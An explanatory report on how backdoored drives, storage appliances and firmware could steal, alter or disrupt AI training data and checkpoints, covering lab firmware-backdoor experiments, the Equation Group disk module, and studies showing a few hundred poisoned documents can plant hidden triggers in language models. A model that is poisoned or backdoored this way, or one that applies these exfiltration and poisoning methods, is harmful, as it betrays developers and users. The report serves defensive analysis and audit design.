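# Backdoors in imported storage hardware and firmware: the risk to AI training and the audits meant to find them

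## How storage serves AI training and what a backdoor in it could do

Data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI) models keep their data on drives and storage servers bought from specialised manufacturers, often abroad. Each device has its own processors, which run firmware, the built-in software that works below the operating system. Buyers can rarely read that firmware or examine the chips that run it, so someone in the supply chain could place a backdoor in either. A backdoor is a hidden function added on purpose to give someone access or control that the owner did not grant.

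A large language model learns by predicting text from an enormous collection stored on drives. Engineers also save copies of the model to drives during training. A storage device that mishandles data could in principle affect what the model learns, who obtains a copy of it, and whether training can continue.

Nobody has publicly reported an AI training run that an attacker compromised through storage hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, covers the AI supply chain from data to hardware, but the real incidents it lists are in software. In late 2022, attackers inserted a malicious package into some installations of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.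 The survey's hardware section covers accelerators (the chips that do the training arithmetic) but not drives. The lack of reported attacks through storage is little evidence either way, since some tampering inside a drive would show no signs that the operator could notice.

### The path of the data

Text and images, mostly from the public web, first go into bulk storage. Engineers filter them, remove duplicates and convert the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model handles as numbers. The resulting cleaned dataset is far too large for anyone to read through.

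During training, the accelerators read this dataset in batches at a modest rate. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), each training step of that model used 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 64 mebibytes every 2.5 seconds, which a handful of ordinary drives could deliver.

Checkpoints put a much heavier load on storage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training state that lets training resume after a failure. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) lists other uses: pausing a run for a more urgent job, studying how a model develops, or going back to an earlier state when training becomes unstable. A single checkpoint may consist of hundreds or thousands of files.

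Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working cluster in unusual detail. Lablup, a South Korean infrastructure company, helped run 504 accelerators in 63 servers to train a 102-billion-parameter model. All the servers shared one two-pebibyte storage system made by VAST Data. When the cluster saved a checkpoint, the model state moved from accelerator memory to a staging buffer in each server's main memory, then across a dedicated storage network to the shared system. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes. In the main phase of training, the cluster saved a checkpoint about every two hours and thirteen minutes, and each save took about 18 seconds.

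At the start of a session, each server loaded about 200 gigabytes from storage into its own memory over some 25 minutes. Traffic on the storage network then fell almost to zero. An attacker inside the storage system would have had a short time to alter what the accelerators read, followed by long stretches with no opportunity. Clusters with less memory or larger datasets would give an attacker more chances.

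Copies accumulate during training. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and the space in use grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes. Every copy and backup is another place to steal from. Backups help less against alteration than against data loss, because a backup made after a change preserves the change. The copies may also be on different kinds of equipment. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team that trained the Apertus model on a Swiss supercomputer moved its datasets to solid-state drives and sent checkpoints to large hard disks. A buyer who wants to know what equipment the data passes through may have to ask several suppliers.

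Along this path the data meets four kinds of processor besides the accelerators and the main processors of the training servers:

- The storage controller in each drive decides where data goes and what comes back on a read.
- The storage server has ordinary processors that assemble many drives into one file system. When a manufacturer sells such a server complete, with its own software, it is a storage appliance.
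- Network cards at both ends run firmware too. In Lablup's cluster the storage network used cards that can place data directly in a server's memory.
- The management controller is a small computer on the server board through which administrators can run the machine remotely, even when it is switched off.

The last of these does not normally handle training data, but it has control over the machine that does. Lablup's cluster kept accelerator, storage and management traffic on physically separate networks so that they would not slow one another down. The separation also makes it harder for a compromised device on one network to reach the others.

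### Memory chips and controllers

A solid-state drive contains at least two kinds of chip, and they differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them. Public argument about foreign storage often doesn't distinguish between them.

Flash memory chips hold the data. *CertiFlash* (Gupta, Kabra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controller sends them three commands: read, program (write) and erase. The controller has processor cores, working memory and firmware, and it maintains a table that links every address the server uses to a physical place on the flash. It needs this table because flash does not allow overwriting in place. The controller writes new data to a fresh page, and the old data stays on its page until the controller erases the whole block containing it. The controller also moves data without any request from the server, to reclaim space and spread the wear.

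A server therefore receives only what the drive's controller returns and cannot read the flash directly. Gupta and colleagues altered the firmware of an SSD built for research, sent it ordinary requests from a Linux machine, and produced ten failures. Six affected what the server received: a read of one user's address returned another user's data. The other four corrupted the drive's internal records in ways that no ordinary read would reveal, and the researchers could confirm them only through a self-test they ran in the firmware. Because they had full control of the board from the start, the experiment establishes what bad firmware can do once it is in place, but not how hard it would be to get such firmware into a commercial drive.

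The same isolation can be useful. In *SxSSD*, Dafoe and Chen (2026) point out that a drive's processor and memory are separate from the server's, so malware that controls the operating system still cannot reach inside the drive. Their design uses this separation to let trusted programs install protections in the drive, such as a way to recover files after a ransomware attack. It assumes that the drive runs its firmware correctly, which a buyer who doubts the supplier cannot take for granted. The isolation also keeps the buyer's own security software out of the drive.

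A flash chip by itself is poorly suited to espionage because it answers commands and has no network connection. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, made a similar argument when American politicians objected to Apple's interest in flash from the Chinese manufacturer Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). In Apple's phones, a separate security processor protects the encryption keys and checks the memory it uses. The group reasoned that a rigged flash chip would cause an authentication error, and the phone would probably get stuck restarting.

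That argument is persuasive for a phone in which Apple controls everything around the flash. It does not apply to a finished drive, where one supplier may provide the flash, the controller and the firmware together. Even in the group's scenario, the owner is left with a broken phone. That is a small harm to one customer, but a similar failure would do considerable harm to a data centre with thousands of drives.

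Memory chips may also take on some of the controller's security role. *Flexible In-NAND Cryptographic Processing for Secure Flash Storage* (2025) notes that standard flash chips have no access control, which leaves them open to malicious firmware. It proposes putting encryption circuits inside the memory chip, beneath the storage cells, to protect data from a malicious controller. The flash maker, until now the supplier of a fairly passive part, would then supply one that makes security decisions.

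### Where an attacker can get in

Many people handle a drive before and after it reaches the data centre. *Data Center Security* (2026), guidance from the law firm WilmerHale, advises American developers to find out where critical equipment and its firmware are designed, manufactured, assembled, programmed, updated and serviced, and who ultimately controls each vendor. It names power, cooling, control, security and network systems but not storage, though the same questions apply to storage.

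Backdoors can enter storage at five points. The table shows how each point relates to the three effects that matter for AI training: theft of data or weights, alteration of datasets or checkpoints, and loss of service.

| Point of entry | Theft | Alteration | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A hidden command or a weak key in every unit | Hard to aim: the designer does not know the buyer's files | A dormant stop function in every unit |
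| Factory | Different firmware or an added chip in some batches | Hard to aim, unless a batch has a known buyer | One batch that fails on cue |
| Shipping | A tampered unit for one known buyer | Feasible after study of that buyer's systems | Only the units in that shipment |
| Update | New code, perhaps with the vendor's own connection as a way out | The attacker can first learn what the buyer stores | Many units at once |
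| Repair | A technician or a returned drive carries data out of the building | Possible through a replacement part | Usually one machine or one site |

An attacker who tampers with a drive's design can reach every customer but knows little about any of them, while one who intercepts a shipment knows the customer but reaches only that one. A malicious firmware update can reach many customers and still target known ones. Because updates arrive after purchase, even a careful supply-chain audit of a sample drive covers only the firmware installed at the time, not later versions.

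Suppliers also normally have access after installation. In the cluster that Lablup describes, five organisations shared the monitoring data, including the storage supplier, VAST Data. Together they traced a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers running but not in tests with two to four. The operators needed the supplier's help, and a rule that shut suppliers out would leave expensive accelerators idle for days.

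### What each effect requires

**A backdoor that steals data needs a way to get it out of the building.** A drive exchanges data only with the server it sits in, and a well-run storage network has no path to the internet. The data must therefore leave through a vendor's support connection, the management network or a second compromised machine, or on a drive returned to the manufacturer for repair.

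Stealing a model over a network also takes time because the files are large. The weights of a model with 102 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 204 gigabytes. At a steady 100 megabits per second, sending them out would take four and a half hours, and a full checkpoint of 1.3 terabytes would take about 29 hours. At one megabit per second, which is more likely to escape notice, the weights alone would take 19 days. The physical route avoids this delay, but it yields little if the data is encrypted under keys that the drive never holds.

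A thief would mostly want the weights. Much of the training text is already on the public web, although private or carefully cleaned collections are also valuable.

**A backdoor can alter data undetected only if nobody checks the data.** An owner who compares files with hashes (short digital fingerprints) made earlier on another machine will detect any change. Even without this check, the attacker has to find the right data. A drive handles numbered blocks rather than files, and large clusters commonly spread each file over many drives, so a single drive holds only fragments. The text is also stored as token numbers and may be compressed. A storage appliance gives the attacker a much better position than a drive because its software works with file names and whole files.

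Checkpoints present an attacker with a different difficulty. Changing the weights arbitrarily would probably damage the model in a way that engineers notice, and changing them for a specific purpose requires detailed knowledge of that model. Most checkpoints are also never read again. The exceptions are those used to restart a run after a failure and the final one, which becomes the product.

Smith and Ingram describe a common format for model files that can run code when loaded, which is how attackers spread malware on Hugging Face. If a laboratory stored its checkpoints in such a format, an attacker who altered one might gain control of the server that opened it, without needing to understand the weights. This is an inference from the Hugging Face attacks, and nobody has reported it happening through storage.

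**A backdoor needs only a trigger to cause a loss of service.** The trigger could be a date, a count of operating hours, a command or an update. The attacker doesn't have to get data out or understand the files. Operators protect against ordinary failures by spreading data redundantly across drives, so that losing one or two does no harm. That protection assumes that drives fail independently, but drives with the same firmware might fail together. WilmerHale advises data centres in general to look for redundant systems that share a vendor or firmware, and to test whether the site can run without vendor support.

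The more accelerators depend on one storage system, the more training a backdoor in it could disrupt. *PRISM* (2026), a study of storage for AI research, reports tests on a single eight-petabyte appliance that served about 8,000 accelerators. Lablup examined 23 runs that ended abnormally and found that each lost about an hour of training on average, because a recent checkpoint was available. But if the storage itself fails, there may be no recent checkpoint, and all training since the last copy that survives elsewhere would be lost.

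### How few altered documents matter

The sheer volume of training data may not protect it against alteration. Researchers studying data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, long assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, a few bad documents among hundreds of millions should be harmless.

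Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the researchers also gave the two smaller sizes half and double that amount. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places. With three repetitions of every combination this made 72 models. The poison taught a hidden trigger: after a certain phrase the model should produce gibberish, and otherwise behave normally. (Researchers in this field call that a backdoor too. "Hidden trigger" is used here to keep it apart from a backdoor in a device.)

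The researchers took 300 text excerpts and compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger phrase. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably in any model. With 250, models of every size learned the trigger, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

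Smaller experiments had similar results. The team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They also fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples in fine-tuning grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

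The study has considerable limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and the behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger. Most importantly here, the study concerned training data in general, not attacks through storage. The researchers themselves put the documents into the datasets, and the attacker they had in mind was someone who publishes text on the web.

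Two later studies tested whether the effects of poisoning survive further training, and they differ on how model size matters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a dataset of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that issue computer commands. With one type of trigger, their largest model, at four billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. With another type, the figure was 10.5%. Larger models were more susceptible, and ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal the problem. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a milder effect, a preference for one named thing over another that needed no trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect,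 but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours by different methods, so it is still unclear how susceptibility changes with size.

The 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 1.7 megabytes in a dataset of about one terabyte, so an attacker in the storage path would have to replace very little data. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says in its own account that attackers have so far had less trouble with the number of documents than with getting any chosen document into a training set. An attacker who controlled a storage appliance would already have access to the training set, but would still have to recognise the right files and escape the owner's checks. Defenders seem to have most to gain by making those two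 steps harder.

Crude sabotage works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's general quality falls as the poisoned share ε of its data grows. They used larger shares than the trigger studies and compared each model with a clean twin:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C·εᵃ

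Here C and a are constants fitted to the measurements, and both vary with model size and training time. A smooth theory of learning predicts a = 2, so that doubling the poison would quadruple the damage, but the measured exponent was not a whole number. Engineers' routine tests during training reveal this kind of damage, but a hidden trigger does not change the test results.

### Backdoor, vulnerability or maintenance function

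Reports about suspicious equipment use the word "backdoor" loosely. Strictly speaking, a backdoor is deliberate and hidden, whereas a vulnerability is an accidental flaw, such as a firmware check that fails to reject a forged update. A maintenance function is deliberate but has a legitimate purpose, and becomes dangerous when the wrong person can use it. Drives can have many such functions. Dafoe and Chen note that NVMe, the standard by which servers communicate with most fast drives, allows each vendor to define its own commands. For example, a command that reads out a controller's memory helps an engineer find a fault, but would help a spy just as much.

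A device's behaviour seldom shows whether its firmware is faulty or malicious. Gupta and colleagues treat the two alike in their threat model, because either can leak or corrupt the same data. To show intent, an investigator needs internal documents, signs of concealment, or proof that somebody used the suspect function.

What the buyer should do depends on whether the weakness is a vulnerability, a maintenance function or a backdoor. A patch from the manufacturer is normally enough to fix a vulnerability. If it is a maintenance function, the buyer can ask to have it disabled or can block access to it. If it is a backdoor, the patch would come from a manufacturer that is either under suspicion or already compromised by an attacker, so replacing the device may be the only sound remedy.

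Testing has limited value for finding backdoors. Gupta and colleagues observe that ordinary drive tests exercise only some of the states the firmware can reach, and may miss a fault that appears only after a particular sequence of requests. Someone writing a backdoor would deliberately hide it in one of these untested states, where accidental flaws can already go unnoticed by chance.

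## Disk firmware backdoors, in the laboratory and in use

In the *CertiFlash* experiment, the researchers controlled the drive from the start. A real attacker has to find a way to communicate with a drive that sits in a locked building with no connection of its own, and to get altered firmware into a commercial drive whose maker publishes neither the code nor the design. Researchers from IBM's Zurich laboratory, the French engineering school EURECOM and several universities worked on the first problem in 2011 and on the second in 2013. In 2015 a Russian security company reported that an espionage group had apparently been able to alter commercial drives since at least 2010.

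### A simulated disk behind a web forum

Most internet services store what strangers send them and later send it back. Kurmus, Gupta and colleagues (2011), in *On the Feasibility of Data Exfiltration with Storage-Device Backdoors*, used this to reach a drive from outside. A forum comment travels from a visitor's browser to a web server, then through a database and a file system to the drive. When someone opens the page, the comment returns by the same route. An attacker can therefore send text to the drive and get it back without connecting to it directly.

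The attacker posts a comment containing a certain marker on a web page hosted by the server. The altered firmware inspects all data the server writes to the drive. When it finds the marker, it interprets part of the comment as a request for the contents of another location on the drive, and stores those contents in place of the comment. The attacker then reloads the page and reads them. The traffic passing through a firewall looks like that of a visitor who posts a comment and then views it.

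The attacker can find a particular file without knowing in advance where it is stored. File systems keep their directories in predictable places, so the attacker can first fetch the start of the drive, work out how its files are arranged, and then follow the directories to the file.

The researchers put the backdoor into the simulated hard disk of QEMU, a program that imitates a complete computer. They did not alter a real drive, for ethical reasons and because software was easier to modify. The simulated computer had one gigabyte of memory and ran the Ubuntu operating system, the Apache web server, a MySQL database and two short scripts that served as a forum. The researchers ran each test 30 times.

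In one test, the researchers fetched the system's password file, which on modern systems lists the user accounts but no longer holds the passwords. This took an average of 40 seconds and nine requests, each of which depended on the answer to the one before. In another test, they posted 500 comments in a row and got back about 1.5 megabytes in 20 seconds, or 74 kilobytes per second.

Caching caused most of the 40-second delay. An operating system keeps recently written data in memory and answers reads from there, so at first the attacker would see the original comment. The researchers posted harmless comments until these pushed the malicious one out of memory, and the page then showed what the drive had stored. The wait would be longer on a server with more memory and shorter on a busier one.

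The backdoor built by Kurmus and colleagues also worked when the database stored text in a different character encoding from the one the attacker typed, and wherever the marker fell within a block of data. It failed when the data was compressed, because compression turns the marker into different bytes depending on the surrounding text. They sketched a way around this but did not build it. They also did not solve the problem of limited content size. A service that accepts only 140 characters per comment leaves little room for a request or for stolen data.

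The backdoor slowed writing by 1.7% when the test bypassed the memory cache and by 3.6% when it did not. The researchers considered the slowdown insignificant and expected a similar one on a physical disk, although a test of a simulated disk on a desktop processor is weak evidence for that.

They also calculated the probability that ordinary data would set off the backdoor by accident, which was about 2 to the power of −24,490 even on a device holding a petabyte. This helps the attacker, because accidental triggers would corrupt files and attract attention. An auditor could also feed random test data to such a drive for years without triggering the backdoor.

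### Ten months of work on a real drive

Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, altered the firmware of an off-the-shelf hard disk. They had no internal documents from the manufacturer, so they relied on public information, such as an internet forum about hard drives, and on the running firmware, which they could copy out through the drive's diagnostic port. The project took roughly ten person-months.

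The researchers packaged the altered firmware as an update that the manufacturer's tool could install. An attacker therefore does not need physical access to the drive or a helper at the factory. Malware with administrator rights on a server could install the update and then delete itself, leaving the operating system clean.

On the real drive, the backdoor reduced write speed by 0.9%, from 37.91 to 37.57 megabytes per second. The researchers saw larger changes when they swapped the cable. With the memory cache switched on, as it normally is, they could not tell the altered drive from an original one.

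The prototype could reliably change data on its way to the disk, but it became unstable when it had to read several other places in succession, which stealing a file requires. The team therefore tested the theft in the simulator. The 2013 paper gives the same timings as the 2011 paper, to the decimal, although it names a different file, the one that holds the scrambled passwords. Both papers probably report the same measurements, so the second should not count as a repetition of the first. Nobody in either study stole a file through a real altered drive.

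Changing data on its way to the disk is enough for a serious attack. Zaddach and colleagues point out that a drive that does this could recognise a system's login program during installation and store a version that lets the attacker in. They did not carry out this attack, but it needs only the part of the prototype that worked.

The researchers concluded that moderately funded criminals could build a backdoor of this kind, citing Jeroen Domburg, who had independently altered a drive from another manufacturer. They also argued that moving a backdoor between models from the same company should take little work, and noted that two companies, Seagate and Western Digital, made almost 90% of all hard disks. Their own results support the conclusion less strongly than they suggest, since ten person-months of work produced an unstable prototype for one drive. Still, the skills have spread. icode4.coffee's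 *HDD Firmware Hacking Part 1*, a hobbyist's account, describes a project to modify drives from several brands to exploit a flaw in the Xbox 360 games console.

Besides encrypting data before it reaches the drive and requiring signed firmware, the team proposed two less familiar defences. One uses the memory cache, where the operating system keeps a copy of data it has just written. The system could read the same data back from the drive at random moments and compare it with the cached copy. An attacker could estimate how long the copy stays in memory and wait until it has gone, so the researchers suggested making that time unpredictable too. They did not test the method, and only conjectured that its overhead would be acceptable.

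The second defence relies on the first code the drive runs at startup, which an update can't change because it is in read-only memory. An examiner could use this code as a root of trust and control which firmware it loads. The researchers were less hopeful about software that checks itself by timing its responses, because the response times of a disk with moving parts are unpredictable.

### The Equation Group's disk module

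Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (February 2015) described the first publicly documented use of altered drive firmware in espionage. The company had traced the attackers, whom it named the Equation Group, back to at least 2001 and counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, including governments, telecommunications companies, military bodies and nuclear research institutes. Most of the group's tools attacked Windows in more familiar ways, but one module could rewrite the firmware of a victim's hard drive.

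The researchers recovered two versions of the module, compiled in 2010 and 2013 if the dates in the files are genuine. The earlier version could alter six categories of drive, sold under the names Seagate, Western Digital, Maxtor and Samsung. The later version could alter twelve categories from more than a dozen brands, adding Hitachi, Toshiba and IBM drives, and solid-state drives from companies such as Micron and OCZ.

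The module replaced the drive's firmware and gave the group's other tools access to a hidden area of the disk where they could store data. Both the new firmware and the hidden area would survive reformatting, which affects only the space that the drive makes available to the computer. The disk that Zaddach and colleagues took apart stored its main firmware outside that space, in a reserved area of the magnetic platters, and a small startup portion on a separate chip. According to Kaspersky's *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there*, altered firmware could in theory also infect a freshly installed operating system the next time the computer started.

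Checking or cleaning such a drive is difficult. Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's lead researcher on the case, told readers in replies below the company's first announcement that drives have a standard command for writing firmware but none for reading it back. Reinstalling the original firmware did not always help, because some areas of the firmware stayed unchanged and one drive rejected an update that it already appeared to have.

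Vitaly Kamluk, another of the company's researchers, told the security news site Threatpost that the attackers had exploited a design weakness rather than a programming error: the drives accepted new firmware from anyone who knew the procedure. He acknowledged that the company had the tool that installed the altered firmware but had never obtained the firmware itself.

Its survival after reformatting is therefore inferred from how drives work and from what the installer was for. The inference is sound, but nobody has published an analysis of the firmware running on a victim's drive, and what else it did there is unknown. Later descriptions do not provide such an analysis. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of attack methods, cites the 2015 report as its source. The security blogger trulycrisp independently examined a publicly available copy of the earlier module,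 and notes in *Drive Firmware Security* that the firmware it installed has never been documented.

Kaspersky found only a few victims of the module. The company suggested that the group kept it for its most valuable targets, and estimated elsewhere that altering firmware in this way takes months of work and costs millions of dollars. Both explanations are plausible, but the count is a minimum. The researchers counted machines on which they had found the installer, and the group's malware could delete itself, so they would have missed a drive altered years earlier if the installer had since gone. Kamluk said that software cannot detect the altered firmware at all, and that someone would have to remove the drive and give it to one of the very few specialists able to analyse it.

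### The evidence for a link to the NSA

The company did not name a country. The case for attributing the module to the United States National Security Agency (NSA) rests largely on a catalogue of the agency's spying tools. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* described the catalogue in December 2013, more than a year before the module became public, and the Associated Press (2013) reported that it dated from 2008.

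*IRATEMONK* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces in full one entry, which describes a tool that hides in a hard drive's firmware. When the computer starts, the drive supplies a substitute for the small record that tells the machine how to load its operating system, and this gives the spies' software control. The entry lists the tool as deployed. Agents could install it over a network or by intercepting equipment on its way to the customer, a practice called interdiction. It worked on desktop and laptop computers without RAID, a method of combining several drives so that they share or duplicate data.

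The drives in the catalogue entry came from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, the same four brands that the module's earlier version covered. Some overlap is to be expected, because any spy would begin with the most common brands, but the entry and the earlier module both omit Hitachi and Toshiba, which also sold many drives at the time.

Names left in the malware also suggest a link to the NSA. The researchers found the code name GROK in a component that records keystrokes, and *Der Spiegel* had published NSA documents that used the same name for a keystroke recorder. Two other names, STRAITACID and STRAITSHOOTER, resemble STRAITBAZZARE, the name of a program in the catalogue entry.

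A former NSA employee told Reuters that the company's analysis was correct (*Russian researchers expose breakthrough US spying programme*, 2015). Another former American intelligence operative confirmed that the NSA had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but did not know which operations used it. The NSA declined to comment.

Further evidence came in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools and attributed them to the Equation Group. The Intercept's *The NSA Was Hacked, Snowden Documents Confirm* (2016) showed that a 16-character tracking code, which a classified NSA manual assigned to a particular program, appeared throughout the leaked files in that same program. This ties the tools to the agency, but not by itself to the Equation Group. Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them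 to Equation malware* (2016) supplied that link by showing that more than 300 of the leaked files contained an unusual version of an encryption method that the company had seen only in the group's malware.

This second step is the weaker one. In *Equation* (2016), the security company Symantec did not accept that the similarity proved a definite link. A reader of the Russian company's article also pointed out that a widely used compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code, makes the supposedly rare substitution by itself. But the catalogue entry, the code names and the former employees support the attribution independently of the cipher, and no rival explanation accounts for all three. There is still no official confirmation.

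### Who was exposed

A buyer who inspected these drives on the day of purchase would have found genuine firmware. The attackers altered it later, or in some cases perhaps during shipping, on products from American, Japanese and South Korean companies. *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013) quotes *Der Spiegel*, which said that all the drive makers in the catalogue except Samsung were American. *Der Spiegel* found nothing in the documents to suggest that the drive makers had helped. The catalogue also listed attacks on equipment from the American company Cisco and China's Huawei.

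Reuters reported that most infections with the group's tools were in Iran, followed by Russia, Pakistan, Afghanistan and China. An Iranian institute was at risk because the attackers were interested in it and because drives from every major brand accepted altered firmware. By 2013, replacing its American drives with Japanese or Korean ones would not have protected it from the disk module.

A drive's origin may have mattered in a less direct way. Raiu told Reuters that there was "zero chance" of rewriting drive firmware from public information, and that the attackers must have had the manufacturers' source code. The absolute claim is wrong, because Zaddach and colleagues had already altered a drive without source code. But access to source code would plausibly explain how one group could produce working firmware for twelve categories of drive, when ten months of academic work had yielded one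 unstable prototype.

It is also unclear how the group might have got the code. Former intelligence operatives told Reuters that the NSA could ask a company for its code directly or pose as a software developer. It could also get code through the security audits that American agencies may demand before they buy a product. Vincent Liu, a former NSA analyst, thought the agency probably kept the code it received for such audits. Western Digital said it had not given its source code to government agencies, and the other drive makers would not say whether they had. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, concluded that the evidence did not show whether the companies had cooperated.

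If Liu is right, a supply-chain audit can itself create a risk. The source code that helps an auditor look for backdoors is equally useful to an attacker designing one. A company that sells to a government is then more exposed to that government's spies, wherever the company is based.

An audit that checked who could replace a drive's firmware, and whether the owner could read it back, could have reduced the danger. It would have found both weaknesses years before 2015, without needing to find an infected drive. Raiu's suggested remedies included a physical switch that blocks firmware changes and a command that lets owners read and check the firmware.

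### A training cluster instead of a web forum

Neither the laboratory studies nor the reports on the Equation Group covered AI training. The forum experiment depended on a service through which the attacker could send commands to the disk and get data back. A training cluster has no public forum. An attacker could send commands through the web data it stores, but this would be a much poorer channel than a forum.

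An attacker could publish a page containing the marker and hope that a crawler collects it for a training set. The marker would be most likely to reach a drive intact where the raw pages are stored, but developers commonly compress these pages, and compression was one of the obstacles that Kurmus and colleagues left unsolved. The marker would then have to survive filtering and conversion into tokens. Conversion follows fixed rules, so an attacker who knew them could allow for it, much as the experimental backdoor allowed for different character encodings. Filtering is harder to get past because the messages in the experiments were long and looked nothing like natural text, and filters are meant to remove such material. The attacker would also have no way of knowing whether a message had arrived.

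Spreading data over many drives also makes the attack harder. In an array with parity, which stores extra data so that the system can rebuild a failed drive, Kurmus and colleagues expected their attack to work only if every drive had the backdoor. In a mirrored pair, a single altered drive would return stolen data only when the system happened to read from that drive. An intruder who alters drives one at a time would therefore achieve little. But a backdoor that arrives with a factory batch or a firmware update may be on every drive in the array, which would remove this protection.

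**Data theft is the part of the experiment that applies least well to AI training.** The attacker in the experiment retrieved data by reloading a page, but outsiders cannot view a training cluster's dataset that way. Even with a forum available, the method would be impractical for stealing a large model. At 74 kilobytes per second, the 204 gigabytes of weights in Lablup's model would take about a month and some 66 million comments. The method is better suited to stealing small secrets such as passwords and encryption keys, which could then give the attacker a faster way to steal data.

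Data could still be stolen from a machine with no network connection. The Equation Group also had a worm, which Kaspersky called Fanny, for computers isolated from the internet. It created a hidden area on USB sticks. When someone plugged an infected stick into an isolated machine, the worm saved information about the machine in the hidden area, then sent it out when the stick was plugged into a connected computer. Commands travelled back the same way. In a data centre, a technician's maintenance equipment could carry data and commands as the stick did. Drives returned for repair are also more of a concern if they have a hidden area that survives formatting, since the owner may believe they are empty.

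**Altering data carries over to AI training better than stealing it, because the backdoor doesn't have to send anything out.** Kurmus and colleagues noted that sending a drive an instruction to change data is easier than getting data back, and changing data was the only thing the 2013 prototype did reliably. Finding the right training data on a drive would still be hard. The login program that Zaddach and colleagues gave as an example is an easier target, because its contents are public and identical on many machines.

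The drives that training servers boot from may be a greater weakness than the drives that hold the dataset. The method in the NSA catalogue takes over a computer as it starts, and a training server holds both the data and the weights in its memory in usable form. The attacker needs no marker, no web data and no knowledge of the model. The catalogue entry covered only personal computers without RAID, and many servers use RAID to mirror their boot drives. But that limit dates from 2008, and many of the Equation Group's known infections were on servers, though not necessarily through disk firmware.

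Rented servers add a further risk. Zaddach and colleagues describe an attacker who rents a whole server for a short time, alters its drive's firmware and returns the server, so that the next customer receives the altered drive. An AI developer that rents whole servers faces this risk unless the provider checks or replaces the firmware between tenants.

The speed measurements apply less easily to modern storage. The 2013 drive wrote about 38 megabytes per second, while Lablup's shared storage took in checkpoints at about 72 gigabytes per second across the whole system. Kurmus and colleagues thought it unrealistic to inspect every write in very fast components such as main memory. Solid-state drives are slower than these components but faster than hard disks, and neither team tested one. A backdoor that searches all incoming data might slow a modern drive enough for engineers to notice, but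 one that acts only at start-up or on a set date would not.

Encryption on the server, one of the proposed defences, is weaker in training clusters. Zaddach and colleagues warned that it gives no dependable protection if the storage can directly read the server's memory, where the keys are. They excluded networks such as InfiniBand for this reason, and the storage network in Lablup's cluster used cards with the same kind of direct memory access.

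The read-back check, however, might suit a training cluster well. Lablup's servers copied each checkpoint into main memory before sending it to storage, so they briefly held a copy that had not passed through a drive. They could read back parts of the stored checkpoint and compare them with that copy. To defeat the check, a drive would have to return the correct data at first and the altered data later. A hash of the in-memory copy, stored elsewhere, would still expose the change.

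## Drive encryption that buyers could not inspect

Encryption should keep data safe when someone steals a drive, returns it for repair or throws it away. In many drives, the controller encrypts the data, so the protection depends on firmware that the buyer cannot read. In 2018, two Dutch researchers disclosed ways to bypass the encryption in popular drives from American and South Korean companies. In June 2023, *Wired* magazine reported that encryption controllers in drives sold to Western government and military buyers came from a subsidiary of a Chinese company that was under American export restrictions.

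### What a self-encrypting drive promises

A self-encrypting drive has a circuit that encrypts all data on its way to the flash and decrypts it on the way back. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) explains that the drive does this even if the owner never sets a password. It uses a disk encryption key that is supposed to stay inside the drive. When the owner sets a password, the drive should use it to encrypt the key, so that nobody can read the data without the password.

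This arrangement lets the owner change the password without re-encrypting the data. It also lets the owner wipe a drive instantly by destroying the key, which is convenient for a data centre that retires thousands of drives. Self-encrypting drives also used to be faster than software encryption, but ordinary processors now have built-in instructions for the same kind of encryption.

The buyer cannot check the encryption by using the drive. The server sends readable data and gets readable data back, whatever the controller has written to the flash. A drive model that used the same key in every unit would appear to work normally. An attacker who knew the key would only need to get hold of the drive later, for example when the owner returned it for repair, so the backdoor would not have to send anything over a network.

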